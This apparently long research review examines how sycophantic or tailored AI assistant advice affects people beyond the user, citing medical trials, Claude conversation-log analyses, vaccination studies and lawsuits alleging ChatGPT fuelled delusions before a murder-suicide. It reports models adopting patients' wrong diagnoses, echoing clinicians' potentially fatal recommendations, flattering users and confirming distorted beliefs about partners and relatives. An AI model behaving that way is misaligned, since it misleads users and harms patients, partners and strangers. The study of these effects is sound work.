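In some rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They saw the advice in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% of rounds with a ten-character code. Twenty of the 69 participants never saw it, and three saw it every time. A doctor who knew her patients could therefore often guess which of them had asked an assistant.

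Finally, the researchers had the city's system skew its advice in the opposite direction from the personal AI's. The average error in final forecasts was 24.9 with this policy and 30.3 without it, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 15.4 points better to 4.5 points worse. The policy was also cruder than the one in the theory, because it made the system's advice exactly as far from the truth as the personal AI's.

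The participants were doing a university course assignment, all saw the tasks in the same order, and received advice the researchers had written beforehand. The city system's advice was slanted in the opposite direction from the personal AI's only in rounds where everyone could see both. The experiment therefore doesn't test the most important prediction here, that people who never consult an assistant end up with worse advice.

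### Patients who arrive with a diagnosis

An assistant's answer sometimes depends on what the patient already believes. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models respond when a patient insists on the wrong diagnosis. They adapted 1,391 cases from medical exam questions and published case reports. Another model played the patient, who described the symptoms and then repeated the mistaken belief three times without adding any medical information.

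The models adopted the patient's diagnosis as their leading one in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a plausible alternative to the correct diagnosis. When the patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors kept dismissing, the models adopted it 43.0% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the two models people are most likely to encounter in free consumer chatbots, adopted plausible alternatives less often, at 10.7% and 15.7%.

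GPT-5.6 Luna nevertheless changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of these conversations, usually to something the patient hadn't suggested. Across the models, a patient who voiced doubt without naming a disease changed the diagnosis more often than most patients who named one. Some changes may have been improvements, because many cases were so hard that the first diagnosis was often wrong. But a patient who pushes back may go to the doctor with a diagnosis that neither the patient nor the assistant had good reason to choose.

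Manoranjan and colleagues open with a case from 2025 in which an AI convinced an elderly man with leukaemia that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make him worse. His son obtained opinions from two doctors who had written a study the AI cited, and both contradicted the AI. The man still refused treatment, and by the time he relented it was too late to save him. His belief made work for the oncologist, the son and the two researchers, none of whom had helped form it.

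### What doctors and patients report

*Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient* surveyed 393 physicians, of whom 56% agreed that AI tools empower patients to make decisions about their health. Fewer, 40.5%, thought the tools had a positive effect on their relationship with patients, while 29.2% disagreed and 30.3% were neutral. They were more sceptical of the information the tools provide. A third disagreed that it was reliable, and only one physician strongly agreed.

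*Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* reports what psychiatrists in South Korea recalled about patients who used AI. One patient regularly discussed his concerns with an AI and brought a summary to the clinic, which his psychiatrist thought made good use of their limited time. Other patients checked their psychiatrist's advice against a chatbot's, compared the two as therapists, or asked for drugs the chatbot had recommended. Patients sometimes trusted the psychiatrist more when the chatbot's advice matched, but some doubted the diagnosis or stopped following the treatment when it conflicted. These recollections show the range of effects but not how common each one is.

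In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, patients checked chatbots' answers against what their doctors told them, and trusted the chatbots less when the two conflicted. By contrast, Shannon (2026), in *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty*, reports that people thought a doctor was lazier and less certain when an AI disagreed with him. In that experiment, a language model played the doctor in a session about managing stress.

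In the physiotherapy model, the cancer patients probably had a high r_A, because they knew their doctors and depended on them. People who judge only the text of an answer may favor the AI instead. In an MIT experiment described by DHInsights, people read answers to medical questions without knowing whether a physician or an AI had written them. They found the AI's answers more thorough and easier to understand, and preferred them even when they were wrong. A doctor who sees a patient once, for ten minutes, may therefore find it much harder to contradict an assistant than a doctor who has treated the patient for years would.

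A patient's use of AI doesn't always affect the doctor's decisions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. A classifier trained to tell from the doctors' notes whether a patient had used the chatbot did little better than guessing, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. That is reassuring, but this chatbot's purpose was to prepare patients for the appointment. A chatbot that had spent a week agreeing with a patient's theory might have a larger effect on the doctor's notes and decisions.

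### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

When a doctor consults an AI assistant, the doctor is its principal and the patient is a third party. If wrong advice changes the diagnosis, the patient suffers most of the harm.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them,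 scores in those cases fell by about 28 points (this report's calculation).

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted the AI, though they were free to ignore it. Like the *Science* study of personal quarrels, the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have alone. Physicians would also soon stop using a tool that was wrong in about half of all cases.

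Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

### When the advice is mostly right

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how doctors answered on their own before they saw AI advice. In this experiment, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

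The doctors did fairly well at telling good advice from bad. They switched to the system's answer 64% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. The system was right in 171 of these disagreements and the doctors in 48. At the same rates of switching, the system would have to be wrong in nearly two-thirds of such disagreements before the doctors did worse with it than without it (the author's calculation).

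Doctors were more likely to abandon a correct answer when a cited source seemed to support the system's wrong one. The doctors judged whether each source supported the system's answer. In cases where they were right and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the support at random, so the wrong answers with convincing sources may also have been more plausible in other ways. Still, selective emphasis could mislead a doctor in the same way, even if every source the assistant shows her is genuine.

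Given these figures, a patient would prefer a doctor who uses the system. But the patients harmed by the 23 new errors would not be the ones helped by the 110 corrections.

Other trials have also found benefits. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) reports one in which physicians with access to a chatbot performed better on several patient-care tasks than physicians without one, and spent more time on each case.

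### A second opinion that repeats the first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if the doctor or the AI analyses a case first. They gave 70 US physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently and then compare its analysis with the doctor's. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others gave theirs first.

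Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, compared with 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The difference between the two AI arrangements could easily be due to chance, but doctors did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, when the AI went first.

The likely reason is that the AI copied the doctor's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. Nearly all the doctors in both groups said that seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their own list. A doctor had little reason for this extra confidence if the AI had repeated her list.

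Most doctors who received a second opinion did at least as well after it as before. Their scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12. An assistant that agrees too readily can therefore still help patients if it also adds something new.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 versions of eight models 61 difficult published cases, along with notes from an imaginary clinician whose list of diagnoses left out the right one. On average, these notes made a model 5.4 percentage points less likely to list the right diagnosis. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Notes from an expert who had listed the right diagnosis raised the rate by 20.4 points, though some of that gain came from copying the notes.

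The misleading notes also recommended harmful next steps, which other clinicians had graded by severity. Over repeated runs, GPT-4o echoed 78% of those graded potentially fatal, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting 11%. Lopez and colleagues found that keeping only the recommendations a model made in more than half of 20 runs cut the average rate for potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also recovered much of the lost accuracy. A doctor could do this herself by asking her question before giving her opinion, or by admitting her doubts when she gives it.

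### What happened to patients in Kenya

In all these experiments, doctors or models worked on written cases, so no patient's health was at stake. The best evidence on real patients comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during visits and point out possible mistakes. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a child's heart problem she would otherwise have missed.

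An earlier study of the tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), found that clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later randomised trial that tested whether patients recovered better. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, under the care of 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care. About half of the officers had the tool. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

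ReachMD reports that treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. If the groups were about equal in size, the difference is roughly ten patients, which could easily be due to chance. The University of Birmingham, whose researchers took part in the study, says the tool is safe and improved clinicians' notes and decisions.

Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, which may be why better decisions did not lead to better outcomes. Because failures were so rare, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit or a small harm. Two weeks is also too short to show the benefit of catching a heart defect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a ten-point gain on written cases means a similar gain for patients.

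AI Consult is also very different from an assistant that flatters its user. It fits its advice to what the clinician has written, but it is meant to raise objections, much like the devil's advocate that Bénabou recommends for organisations. The trial therefore suggests that tailored but candid advice does patients no great harm, but it doesn't show how a more agreeable tool would have affected them.

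### Vaccination, where a belief reaches strangers

A patient's beliefs can also affect people who never meet him or his doctor. Someone who is immune to an infection usually can't pass it on, so an outbreak dies out once enough people are immune. If one case would infect R people in a population with no immunity, the share who need to be immune is

1 − 1/R

For a disease with an R of 10, this *herd-immunity threshold* is 90%. Above it, each case infects fewer than one other person on average, which protects newborn babies and others who can't have the vaccine. (The formula assumes that people mix evenly and that immunity is complete.)

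An assistant could do harm here without saying anything false. Suppose that 92% of a town is immune. A mother who worries about side effects asks her assistant how likely her son is to catch the disease, and it truthfully answers that he is very unlikely to. If she cares only about her son, she may decide to skip the vaccine. If enough parents act on the same answer that immunity falls to 88%, the disease can spread again. Under the earlier model of biased beliefs, other people would be better off if each parent slightly overestimated the danger. They would be equally well off if the assistant truthfully added that vaccinating her son also protects other people's babies.

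In trials, chatbots that promote vaccination have sometimes changed what people do. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* studied 2,671 parents of girls aged 12 to 15 in China, where most families pay for the vaccine themselves. HPV is a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer, so the vaccine mainly benefits the girl but also helps protect her future partners. Over two weeks, 7.1% of parents with the chatbot had their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of parents without it. The chatbot also led more parents to consult a health professional about the vaccine (49.1%, compared with 17.6% without it).

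That trial compared the chatbot with usual care, and a chatbot may be no better than a good leaflet. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) reports a trial with 1,297 parents of children who had not had the HPV vaccine. A short chatbot conversation made parents more willing to vaccinate than no intervention, but it worked no better than ordinary public health materials, and the effect had disappeared by 45 days. The Chinese parents had the chatbot for two weeks and could act while they were still using it, which may be why more of them did.

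The flu vaccine is a better test of effects on strangers, since healthy young adults have less to gain from it than the frail people they might infect. *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* found that about 68% of South Asians in Hong Kong who used a chatbot had a flu vaccination within three months, compared with 2% of a control group. The same paper cites another Hong Kong programme, for people aged 65 or over, where the figures were 50.5% and 35.5%. The 66-point gap in the first study is much larger than those in the other trials, so persuasion alone probably doesn't explain it. Practical help with getting vaccinated may account for some of it.

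These chatbots were all designed to promote public health by encouraging people to accept the vaccine. A sycophantic assistant would encourage a mother who was keen on the vaccine but might confirm the fears of one who wasn't. Parents with similar doubts often live near one another and send their children to the same schools, so a town's average vaccination rate could stay above the threshold while an outbreak spread through one neighbourhood.

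## Records of real use: reviews, conversation logs, surveys and court cases

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose what people discussed with an assistant. Evidence about what happens when people choose for themselves comes mainly from stored conversations and lawsuits. A small body of research also covers assistants built for one person that end up involving others.

### What researchers have studied

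Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*. Each study had to examine an assistant organised around one user, show that it came to involve someone else, and give evidence or an argument that this created a risk. The team searched five databases of computing research for work from January 2022 to September 2026 and screened 3,470 titles and abstracts. They found ten of the 58 studies through Google Scholar and citations.

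The review identifies five ways this happens. Several people may share an account, a conversation or a household device. An assistant may write to other people or negotiate with them for its user. Users with separate accounts may depend on the same stored data. A user's emails and documents may contain information about a friend or colleague. Microphones and cameras may pick up people nearby.

Across the 58 studies, the reviewers counted 118 separate risks and sorted them into five groups.

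| Kind of risk | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information reaches the wrong person | 52 | A shared voice assistant reveals what another user confided |
| Unclear authority over the assistant | 21 | A counterpart pressures a negotiating assistant into revealing its user's limits |
| Confusion about who is speaking to whom | 20 | An assistant answers a remark meant for someone else |
| Poor coordination of a group | 17 | A travel plan leaves out one traveller's preferences |
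| Social disruption | 8 | People sharing an account find each other's prompts about a disagreement and argue over them |

None of the five pathways involves what the user comes to believe. If a firm owner's assistant convinces her that her supplier is cheating, the review's scheme covers the supplier only as someone her messages describe, and the main concern is his privacy. The *Science* study of personal quarrels is not among the 58. The review does include the chip-trading experiment by Zhu and colleagues, citing its finding that players who overrode the AI's proposals could leave their counterparts with worse deals.

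The shortage of work on beliefs partly reflects the review's search terms, which included phrases such as "bystander", "multi-user" and "without consent" but not "sycophancy" or "persuasion". Chen and colleagues warn that their counts don't measure how common or serious the risks are in real use. They collected only risks, so the review can't show whether other people gain or lose overall.

### A week of conversations with Claude

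*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative record of beliefs about other people. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they used Claude models to read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three questions: whether the assistant could have given the user a distorted picture of reality, whether the user handed over moral judgments to it, and whether the user let it make personal decisions or write personal messages.

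A severe distortion of reality means, for example, that the assistant confirmed a delusion or made up information. The study also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. The author calculated the counts in the table from the percentages.

| What the model found | Share of conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
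| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |

These figures cover every subject, including users who believed they were prophets, so the rates for beliefs about other people must be lower. But other people's thoughts and motives were the most common subject of the distortions rated moderate or severe. When users left moral judgments to the assistant, they most often asked it to judge someone in their own lives. The assistants usually confirmed what a user already suspected and seldom invented anything.

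Problems were much more common in personal conversations. About 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate rating on one of the three questions, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software made up around 40% of all use, so an average over all conversations understates the risk to partners and relatives.

### What users did, and how they rated it

In one group of conversations, the assistant repeatedly described users' partners as manipulative, abusive or narcissistic and told the users to leave. Some users ended relationships as a result. In another group, users in disputes with neighbours, relatives and business opponents used the assistant's judgments to justify increasingly aggressive actions.

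The clearest evidence of harm comes from two smaller groups of about 50 cases each. Users in the first group had come to believe elaborate false stories, such as that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them. Some sent confrontational messages or ended relationships as a result, and most of them went on believing the story. Users in the second group had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted or coached them to write. Many quickly regretted sending them, and the messages often damaged the relationship or made a conflict worse.

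Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did conversations in which users had visibly adopted a distorted belief. The share was well below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted or judged against their own values.

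This fits the earlier point that ratings measure how comforting a belief is better than they measure the harm it does. If a user sends his sister an angry message, she can affect the rating only if her reaction makes him regret sending it.

Ratings are not the only influence on training, however. The researchers also tested a reward model on 360 prompts chosen because they tended to produce the worrying kinds of reply. Picking the replies it scored highest did not change the rate of worrying replies much, so this reward model would have neither made the problem much worse nor corrected it.

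The share of rated conversations with these problems rose during 2025, with a sharp increase around June. The researchers can't tell whether the models changed, users became more willing to confide in them, or different people began leaving ratings.

### What a transcript leaves out

The study probably undercounts cases in which users acted on bad advice. It looked at each conversation separately, so it would miss a user who ended a friendship but didn't mention it in the same chat. The first model also discarded roughly a tenth of the conversations that deserved a moderate or severe rating.

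It may overcount harm to other people, though, because nobody checked whether the assistant's judgments were right. An assistant that calls a woman's partner abusive may be correct, in which case leaving him is good for her and he has no reasonable complaint. The transcript contains only her account, so the model that rated it had no more information about him than the assistant did.

There is also no comparison group. Friends who hear one side of a quarrel often take that side too, and some of these users would have sent an angrier message without the assistant's help. To measure the assistant's effect, researchers would need to know what similar people did after talking to a friend or to nobody.

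Two of the researchers' choices matter particularly for third parties. They excluded conversations in which a user showed malicious intent, because they didn't think an assistant should help such a user achieve their goals, so the figures leave out the people most determined to hurt someone. They also judged each conversation by the user's own values. If a firm owner got accurate advice on how to avoid paying a supplier, and was happy to follow it, the conversation would not count as a problem.

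Anthropic acknowledges that analyses published by AI companies often answer the companies' own questions, and that the public collections of conversations available to other researchers lean towards casual use. To help, it has let three outside institutions run their own studies on Claude data. This makes the choice of questions more independent, but the logs still show only the user's side.

### Asking the people on the other side

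Surveys can reach people who deal with AI users but don't appear in the conversation logs, such as the 393 physicians who described their experience with AI-informed patients. Doctors are unusually good witnesses because they see many patients and can compare those who mention a chatbot with those who don't. A sister or former partner usually deals with only one user and may never learn that the person used an assistant.

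Surveys of users are easier to run, but we learn less from them about anyone else. If half of all users said they had asked a chatbot about a relationship, we would know that many partners might be affected, but not whether they were better or worse off. People's descriptions of their main uses can also leave out personal ones. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. Those teenagers could also be asking it about their friends.

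Researchers could instead ask a random sample of adults whether anyone had quoted a chatbot's verdict at them during an argument, and what happened next. The answers would let them estimate how often this happens across the whole population, which neither logs nor lawsuits can show. The survey would still miss people who argued with a user without knowing that the user had consulted a chatbot.

### Going to law with an assistant's help

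If a firm owner sues her supplier, the court file contains documents from both sides. Sharma and colleagues found assistants writing legal documents for users and giving verdicts on their legal disputes, so some of what assistants tell people probably ends up in court.

An assistant can affect an opponent here in two ways, by making a claimant more confident and by making it cheaper for her to sue. To see how the two combine, return to the settlement example, with its $100,000 claim and trial costs of $10,000 a side. Suppose that the claimant now represents herself with an assistant's help, which cuts her cost to $2,000 without changing her 50% chance of winning. (The figures are again the author's own.)

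| Claimant's belief about her chances | With a lawyer | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (accurate) | They settle at $50,000 | They settle at $54,000 |
| 65% (overconfident) | They settle at $57,500 | They go to trial, where she nets $48,000 on average and he pays $60,000 |

When litigation is cheaper, the accurate claimant has less to fear from a trial, so she gains $4,000 at the defendant's expense. Bargaining also breaks down more easily, because the two people's errors now only have to add up to more than 12 percentage points instead of 20. A claimant whose overconfidence would previously have won her a better settlement now goes to trial, which costs the defendant $2,500 more than that settlement and uses the court's time.

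The burden on the opponent may be justified. If the supplier really owes the money and the owner couldn't have afforded a lawyer, the assistant lets her recover it. A count of lawsuits brought without lawyers would show how much extra work opponents and courts face, but not how much of it was unjustified. It would help to know whether judges dismissed a larger share of these claims after assistants became common. Even then, court files don't normally show what an assistant told the person who wrote the documents, so it would be hard to tell whether people sued because they were overconfident or because suing had become cheaper.

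### When a delusion is about someone else

In the most serious cases, a chatbot allegedly helped convince a user that someone close to them was an enemy. AP's *Open AI, Microsoft face lawsuit over ChatGPT’s alleged role in Connecticut murder-suicide* (2025) describes the death of Suzanne Adams, 83. Police said her son killed her and then himself in August 2025. Her estate is suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. According to Fortune (2025), the estate wants damages and an order requiring OpenAI to install safeguards.

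Police determined that the killing took place, but ChatGPT's role in it is a claim made by the estate. Even a complete transcript could show only that ChatGPT agreed with the son's suspicions, not what he would have done without it, and the lawsuit itself describes him as already mentally unstable.

The son's estate has also sued, claiming that ChatGPT foreseeably reinforced his belief that his mother was behind attempts on his life (Law360, *ChatGPT Reinforced Delusions, Led To Murder-Suicide, Man’s Estate Says*, 2026). If the two estates are right, the belief was disastrous for him as well as for his mother, so even an assistant designed only to protect his welfare would have had strong reason to challenge it.

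*OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a case in which an anonymous woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions about her. She alleges that he used it to write false reports, styled as clinical assessments, that portrayed her as abusive and dangerous, and sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. According to her complaint, he could not otherwise have produced such authoritative-looking documents so quickly or in such numbers. If her account is correct, ChatGPT both reinforced his delusions and helped him spread them to other people.

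Her complaint is also an unusual record because the third party is alive and giving her own account, but it presents one side of the dispute and was written to win the case.

Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce, and then helped her plan to kill him. The alleged early exchanges resemble the conversations in which Claude called users' partners abusive, but almost none of those conversations can have led to anything comparable.

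Lawsuits are a very poor guide to how often chatbots contribute to harm or prevent it. People sue after a catastrophe, not when a chatbot has talked a frightened man out of suspecting his mother. A handful of cases also can't show that chatbots have made a crime more common, because some users would commit it anyway. Sharma and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025. If, hypothetically, one person in ten million would commit a certain crime in a given year without any encouragement, that would include about 80 of those users, some of whom would have discussed it with ChatGPT. The cases could still show that a chatbot can contribute to such a crime, if a court accepts the evidence.

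### How OpenAI has answered

In June 2026, OpenAI said of other cases that its models had repeatedly encouraged the people involved to seek real-world support (Fortune, 2026). A model could do this and still reinforce a delusion in the same conversation. A fair assessment would need the whole conversation, including how the assistant responded when the user rejected its advice.

OpenAI's legal arguments are clearest in cases about a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman or helped him plan, but the cases don't centre on a delusion about a particular person. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. In Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI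 In Shooting Suit*, a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company.

The argument about knowledge may be harder to make in cases like that of Suzanne Adams, because a user who is afraid of his mother may talk about her constantly to an assistant, while one who plans a crime may hide it. Whether that creates any duty towards her is a legal question that data on how chatbots behave can't settle.

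### The states' lawsuits

ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that after the Connecticut lawsuit, 42 attorneys general wrote to the major AI companies demanding stronger safeguards and more testing. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings.

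Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one set of allegations than eight independent ones. They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted, assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. The complaints cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged.

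According to Levy, OpenAI replied that it has already built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. The company also said it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

The states are suing under consumer protection laws, and the consumers are mostly ChatGPT's users and their parents. The complaints cite people harmed by users as examples of what can go wrong. A judgment that OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's safety would not establish how often ChatGPT turns users against other people, or whether any particular victim would have been safe without ChatGPT.

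The suits might still produce better evidence than anything now public. Before a trial, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. The states could ask how often OpenAI's tests found ChatGPT confirming a user's suspicions about a relative or partner, and how that rate changed between models. Those figures would include the total number of cases tested, and they would cover the chatbot that, according to the complaints, has nearly half of the American market.

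## Whether an assistant loyal to one person can take account of others

The state lawsuits mainly accuse OpenAI of failing the people who use ChatGPT. A user's supplier or neighbour might instead complain that they were harmed because an assistant served its user faithfully. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) calls the first kind of failure a problem of direct alignment and the second a problem of social alignment.

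In one example, a man called Mark has a recommendation system that keeps people on a social network but also polarises their politics. Which kinds of alignment have failed depends on how Mark reacts when he finds out. If he carries on, the system is doing what he wants and only its social alignment has failed. If he is dismayed, its direct alignment has failed too, because he gave it too narrow a goal.

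Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, though they acknowledge that these may be different people. With ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI builds the assistant and a firm owner tells it what she wants. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, treats the user and the developer as separate parties, alongside the assistant and society. On this account, an assistant is misaligned if it unduly favours one of the four at another's expense. When an assistant tells the owner a comforting story about her supplier, it may be favouring her over society, or it may be favouring a developer who wants her to keep subscribing, and the supplier loses the same money in both cases.

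There are at least five ways to protect him without giving up on a personal assistant. The user may care about him, or need his goodwill. The developer may require accuracy, or have the assistant count his welfare directly. Or he and the user may share one assistant. The table applies most of these to the earlier illustration, in which a comfortable belief of size b gives the user 2b − 5b² and costs a third party 1.5b. (All the figures are the author's own.)

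| How the belief is chosen | Bias | User | Third party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a selfish user | 0.20 | +0.2000 | −0.3000 | −0.1000 |
| For a user who counts the other person's loss at 20% of her own | 0.17 | +0.1955 | −0.2550 | −0.0595 |
| For a selfish user whose mistakes harm her three times as much | 0.07 | +0.0667 | −0.1000 | −0.0333 |
| By a rule of accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counting both people equally | 0.05 | +0.0875 | −0.0750 | +0.0125 |
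| Counting both equally, but overestimating the harm twofold | −0.10 | −0.2500 | +0.1500 | −0.1000 |

### When the user cares about other people

Most people care about others to some extent, and an assistant loyal to a kind person would treat others kindly on her behalf. Korinek and Balwit point out that if an operator were perfectly altruistic, direct and social alignment would be the same.

In the illustration, ordinary kindness isn't enough to keep the user's comfortable belief from leaving the pair worse off than the truth would. She would have to count the other person's loss at least two-thirds as much as her own.

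Concern for others matters much more with voting. In the earlier example, a citizen's mistaken vote had an expected cost of a tenth of a cent to her and a total of $20,000 to twenty million other people. If she values a stranger's dollar at only a thousandth of her own, the mistake should matter to her as much as losing $20. An assistant that served everything she cared about would then have a decent reason to correct her views on the tax. But Caplan's voters don't seem to think this way when they form their opinions, so the assistant could not learn of her concern from her thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

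This approach is weak because people's concern for others depends on what they believe about them. A firm owner who likes her supplier will stop caring about him once she is convinced that he is cheating her. An assistant that tailors her beliefs can therefore remove the concern that was supposed to restrain it. This is most likely to happen in disputes, when the other person most needs protection.

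Korinek and Balwit raise a different problem, which is that an altruist may be wrong about what other people want. If nothing corrects her, she imposes her own preferences on them. For example, a user who feels sure her sister would be happier if she left her husband may sincerely want the assistant's help in breaking up the marriage.

### When the user needs other people's goodwill

A selfish owner may also treat her supplier well because she needs him. Suppose she can withhold £1,000 from him, but would then lose a relationship worth £300 a year, starting next year. If she values money at 20% less for each year she waits for it, the relationship is worth £1,200 today, so she should pay him. If there is an even chance that he will accept the loss and keep supplying her, her expected cost falls to £600 and she does better by withholding the money.

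An assistant that took her long-term interests seriously would at least do this calculation with her. Sycophantic assistants cause some of their harm to third parties by failing to do it. The Claude users who quickly regretted the angry messages it had drafted for them would have been better off with an assistant that considered how the recipients might reply.

In the table, the user's mistakes harm her more when she depends on other people's goodwill. If they harm her three times as much, the harm to the third party falls by two-thirds, but she and the third party together are still worse off than they would be if she believed the truth.

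Goodwill also protects only people who notice the harm, know who caused it and can do something about it. Other voters can't trace a bad law to one citizen's chat with an assistant. A stranger who catches an infection from an unvaccinated child will probably never know whose child it was, and a supplier with only one large customer can't afford to lose it. Korinek and Balwit make a similar point about informal social norms, which they think work best within human communities and influence corporations and governments only through the people who work there.

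### What accuracy prevents

A developer could forbid the assistant to tell users anything false. In the illustration, this removes the third party's entire loss, along with the user's comfort. It also removes useful illusions, such as the food-bank volunteer's. A great advantage is that the developer can often check a statement against the facts without knowing anything about the people it might affect.

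The obvious gap is selective emphasis, which can mislead even when every statement is true. Suppose the owner's contract has four relevant clauses. Two each double her odds of winning in court and two each halve them, leaving her with an even chance. If the assistant explains only the two that favour her, and she doesn't suspect there are others, she will put her odds at four to one, or 80%. In the settlement example, bargaining broke down when the two sides' errors added up to more than 20 percentage points. Her error alone is 30 points, so the case goes to trial.

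Even a stricter rule that required the assistant to mention every important fact could leave people worse off. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971) that complete and accurate information can have this effect, because people can insure one another against an event only while they don't know whether it will happen.

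In an example of the author's own, Ann and Ben have 100 each. A flood will reduce one of them to 36, and each is equally likely to be the victim. Each person's satisfaction is the square root of what they have left. If neither knows who will be flooded, they can agree to share the loss and each end up with 68. The table shows their average satisfaction in this and other cases.

| Who knows in advance where the flood will strike | Ann | Ben |
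|---|---|---|
| Neither, so they share the loss | 8.25 | 8.25 |
| Ann, but Ben has no idea that she knows | 9.12 | 7.12 |
| Ann, and Ben realises that she knows | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Both | 8.00 | 8.00 |

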